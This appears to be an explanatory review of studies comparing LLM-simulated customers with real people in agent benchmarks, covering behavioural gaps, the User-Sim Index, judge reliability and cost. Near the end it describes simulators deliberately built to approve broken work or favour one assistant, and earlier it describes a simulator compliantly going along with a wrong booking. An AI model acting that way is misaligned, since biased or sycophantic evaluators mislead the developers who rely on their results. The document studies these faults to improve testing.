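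GPT-5 screened the human conversations and removed those where people hadn't played their role or answered the survey properly. In a trial on 51 conversations that a researcher had also checked, it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. If it tended to reject impatient or careless customers, the study may understate how difficult real customers are.

### Four differences in behaviour

The researchers compared customers' style, the information they gave per turn, how they handled clarification and how they reacted to errors. The table shows some of the largest differences.

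| Behaviour | Measure | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| | Turns with polite wording | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Information | Identifiers per turn, such as order numbers | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Clarification | Turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| | Turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
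| Reaction to errors | Turns that change strategy | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1%, CoSER-8B 16.5% |

In the air purifier task, the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences that began with "Sure!" The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. Zhou, Sun and colleagues present this as an example of people revealing information gradually, but it is better evidence of a difference in style, because some of the extra turns came from the assistant failing at first to find the person's account.

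In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong booking, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the customer and was told that a booking was not for the trip it had described, it apologised and asked the assistant to add three bags to that booking anyway. Simulated customers this agreeable can hide the confusion that a test is supposed to reveal.

The measure of reactions to errors is the least reliable of the four, because a program counts words and phrases without checking whether an error came first. For example, the program counts "instead" as a sign of a changed strategy. One person began a conversation by asking to exchange a luggage set for the same one "in red instead", which would apparently count even though the assistant had not yet written anything.

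### Why the assistant did worse with people

The assistant succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, cooperating through errors and never getting truly frustrated.

Newer evidence casts doubt on part of this explanation. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested GPT-5.5 as the assistant on 375 tasks from the same family of benchmarks, with seven simulators. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the assistant asked for it, but the assistant's success rate was on average 4.3 points lower when they did so. Early disclosure mainly saved work, about one tool call per successful conversation, so the assistant passed a slightly different test from the one the designers intended.

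People's own mistakes may explain more of the gap. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users on τ-bench's shopping tasks. They judged the user mainly responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Someone playing Daiki Johnson can misread the instruction and return the wrong item, so the assistant fails the database check. Real customers are careless too, but they usually know what they want to return. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from asking people to play a role.

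*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer cannot decide against the goal it has been given. The same is true of a person role-playing a customer under task instructions, so the experiment does not show how often real customers would lose patience and leave.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as the assistant, succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. In Jain and Sandhu's test, the average ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. A developer who tested two assistants, each with a different simulator, could easily mistake a gap this large for a difference between the assistants.

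### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues first score each behavioural measure with

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is people's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty exactly twice as often as people, so it gets 100 × 2 × 7.3/(14.6 + 7.3) = 66.7. A simulator that did so half as often would get the same score. For very short turns, GPT-4o gets only 6.7. Averaging the measures for each kind of behaviour gives four scores, D1 to D4.

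The User-Sim Index (USI) combines these with two other components:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the assistant's success rate with simulators differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference in success rate at each level, and average these differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's ratings.

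For DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored highest, the calculation is

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6 = 76.0

The table compares it with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with the scores from comparing groups of people with one another.

| Component | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (D1) | 45.1 | 44.1 | 87.4 |
| Information (D2) | 86.6 | 67.1 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 48.9 | 88.0 |
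| Reaction to errors (D4) | 87.6 | 45.3 | 93.5 |
| Success rates, 100(1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 89.9 | 91.9 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 74.3 | 75.1 | 97.4 |
| USI | 76.0 | 61.7 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek scores 76.0 overall but writes little like a customer. Its style score is about half that of real people, and this shortfall accounts for around 40% of the total gap. That may matter little when testing database changes, but it matters a lot when testing how assistants cope with curt or ambiguous messages.

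The index also combines similarity in behaviour with similarity in success rates, although a simulator that does better on one may do worse on the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved much less like people than DeepSeek did, yet its success rates were slightly closer to people's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as closely as the groups of people matched one another, with an ECE of 0.081, but had a USI of only 60.3. For predicting success rates, it would be a better choice than the top-ranked simulator.

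The similarity formula compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety between customers. If half of all people were polite in every message and the other half in none, a simulator whose customers were each polite in half their messages would score 100.

More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, although newer GPT models tended to score higher than older ones. Telling a simulator how people behave did not solve the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

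### What the ratings and the database check miss

Language models also rated the assistant more generously than people did. On the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated how human the assistant seemed 1.11 points higher on average, which is 55% of the range of the three-option scale (no, partially and yes). For overall performance, the difference was 18% of the range. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. Some participants complained that the chat window showed the assistant's intermediate steps, which may have made it seem more robotic to them.

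The result of the database check was only weakly related to how people judged the conversation. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of cases where the assistant failed the check (a reward of 0), and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of cases where it passed (a reward of 1). They rated efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities almost the same whether it passed or failed.

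The check can be right even when the customer disagrees with it. A customer who asked for a PayPal refund cannot see that the assistant sent the money to an old credit card, so the database is better evidence than their opinion. An assistant that correctly refuses a request also passes the check, even though the customer leaves without what they wanted. The check may also be wrong, because a task can have more than one acceptable outcome and later audits found errors in some τ-bench tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the disagreements are of each kind. Their results are good evidence that the reward cannot replace a rating of the conversation, but weaker evidence that it misjudges whether the task succeeded.

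### Which people a simulator represents

A simulator that matched the average person could still be a poor substitute for many users. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries attempt a selection of 18 shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives results for people aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average difference between the assistant's success rates with people and with GPT-4o playing the user, calculated the same way as ECE.

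| Group | Success rate | Difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates differed significantly between the American groups, but not between countries. Across all ages, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. It took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The statistical model adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but the groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap.

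Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. The first result is partly due to how the hardest tasks were defined. They were the tasks the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs, and it succeeded 30.8% of the time on them with Americans. An assistant with a 20% chance of completing a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so running the same simulation again would probably produce some successes too. Chance failure in the simulated runs explains less well why success fell to 39.0% with people on tasks where it had been 60% in simulation.

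Simulated users were about twice as likely as people to use polite wording in this study too. But both used a similar number of words per turn, so the wordiness that Zhou, Sun and colleagues observed may depend on the simulator or its instructions.

### When simulators agree with people

Simulators can still be useful if they rank assistants as people would. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. GPT-4o then simulated users doing the same tasks, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the assistants.

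When the simulator had a basic prompt, its ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving it a profile of a real user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The most useful profile for tutoring described how the person interacted, including message length and how they gave feedback. For writing, the most useful profile also included their background knowledge and preferences.

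These correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, such as one assistant's conversations about emails, so they do not show that a simulator can predict a single user's rating. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to every assistant except two weak Phi-3 models. A simulator that always ranked those two last and put the other seven in random order would have an expected correlation of about 0.52, close to the 0.55 for the basic prompt. Developers usually need to tell apart assistants that are all reasonably good, which is harder.

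The profiles also came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator was supposed to reproduce, so they may have contained hints about how those conversations went. A fairer test would take the profile from one conversation and have the simulator predict the same person's rating of another.

People are an imperfect standard, since two people who wrote about the same topic with the same assistant gave it different interaction ratings 78.5% of the time. Their score of 97.4 for agreement on ratings in the User-Sim Index therefore seems surprisingly high. But even if the true figure were 75, their overall score would fall only to about 89, well above every simulator's.

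Comparing simulators with ordinary chat logs avoids the problems of role-play, because the users had their own reasons for chatting. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) used about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from health to song writing. Seven simulators attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. Most of them wrote more than real users, disclosed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102.

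Such personas made every tested model disclose information less realistically, which seems to contradict *SimulatorArena*, where profiles helped. The results probably differ because Dou and colleagues based each profile on a real person, whereas a language model invented these personas to suit the task. A simulator told that it is a newly diagnosed diabetic may mention the diagnosis far more often than a real patient would.

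UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' messages, was closest to people on most of Liu, Yun and colleagues' measures. But its User-Sim Index on τ-bench was only 62.0, probably because it follows detailed instructions poorly. It also had an advantage on the chat logs, since some of them came from its training collection. Developers should therefore test a simulator on the kind of conversation they will use it for.

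### Testing the judge and the simulator

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta checks an LLM judge and a user simulator before relying on them. For the judge, they compare its labels with labels that people have independently reviewed, and calculate

net detection rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

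Suppose a judge flags 70 of 100 faulty conversations and 15 of 100 sound ones. Its net detection rate is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags faulty and sound conversations equally often scores 0. Measured changes in the fault rate shrink by the same factor. If a new version of the assistant reduced faults by 10 percentage points, the share of conversations this judge flags would fall by only 5.5 points on average, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

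Meta's judge had been in use for more than a year when auditors first measured it this way. On failures caused by the assistant's own limitations, it scored −0.022, no better than chance, even though the measures of its separate parts had looked acceptable. After repeated revisions it reached 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people working with the judge's help. On failures caused by missing business information, the judge scored 0.686, higher than the 0.553 for people working with its help.

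The study was not a controlled experiment, because the guidelines, judges and reviewers' training all changed during the same period. Reviewers also sometimes had to correct the reference labels. Still, the study shows that a judge can run for a long time without anyone noticing that it cannot detect the failures it is supposed to find.

Luo and Gao set four requirements for the simulator:

- It expresses everything the original user wanted and adds no new requests.
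- It keeps to the user's persona and known facts.
- Its messages are understandable and do not reveal its instructions.
- Repeated runs with an unchanged assistant give similar results.

The first requirement matters most. If a real customer asked about a delivery date and a refund, the simulated customer must ask about both and nothing else, even if the assistant leads the conversation somewhere unexpected. Otherwise the assistant's score could change because the task changed. Luo and Gao report figures only for the judge, so it is unclear how well their simulator meets these requirements.

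*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether existing measures of simulators can detect known faults. The team deliberately gave simulated users ten faults, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one assistant, and then applied versions of four existing sets of measures. The set based on *SimulatorArena* detected six of the faults, and the set based on *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. The second result is understandable because that set compares average behaviour, and a simulated customer with the wrong goal can still write messages of a realistic length. The team's own new measures detected all ten faults, but the team had also chosen the faults.

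### The case for simulation

Simulated conversations are far cheaper. In *SimulatorArena*, each cost about $0.10, while a conversation with a person cost $5.33 to $6.50 and usually took more than 20 minutes. Simulation also makes much larger experiments possible. On τ-bench, the 31 simulators held over 15,000 conversations, compared with 495 for the people.

Repeating a test is easier with a simulator, because people remember a task they have already done. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. An assistant with a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed four times in a row only 24% of the time. With a simulator, a developer can also repeat a failed conversation after fixing a bug, or test how an assistant handles abusive users without asking anyone to be abusive.

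A simulator can be useful for many purposes without matching people's success rates exactly. If it raises every assistant's success rate by 14 points, their ranking stays the same. Neither Zhou, Sun and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues can show whether simulators inflate all assistants' rates equally, because each tested only one assistant with people. They may not, since the automatic scorers in DSTC12 overrated Mistral in particular. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues made simulated users favour one assistant, the assistants' ranks changed, but none of the four existing sets of measures detected the bias.

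Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain. Developers should report whether the ranking stays the same. At *SimulatorArena*'s prices, 10,000 simulated conversations would cost about $1,000, and 150 with people would cost slightly less.
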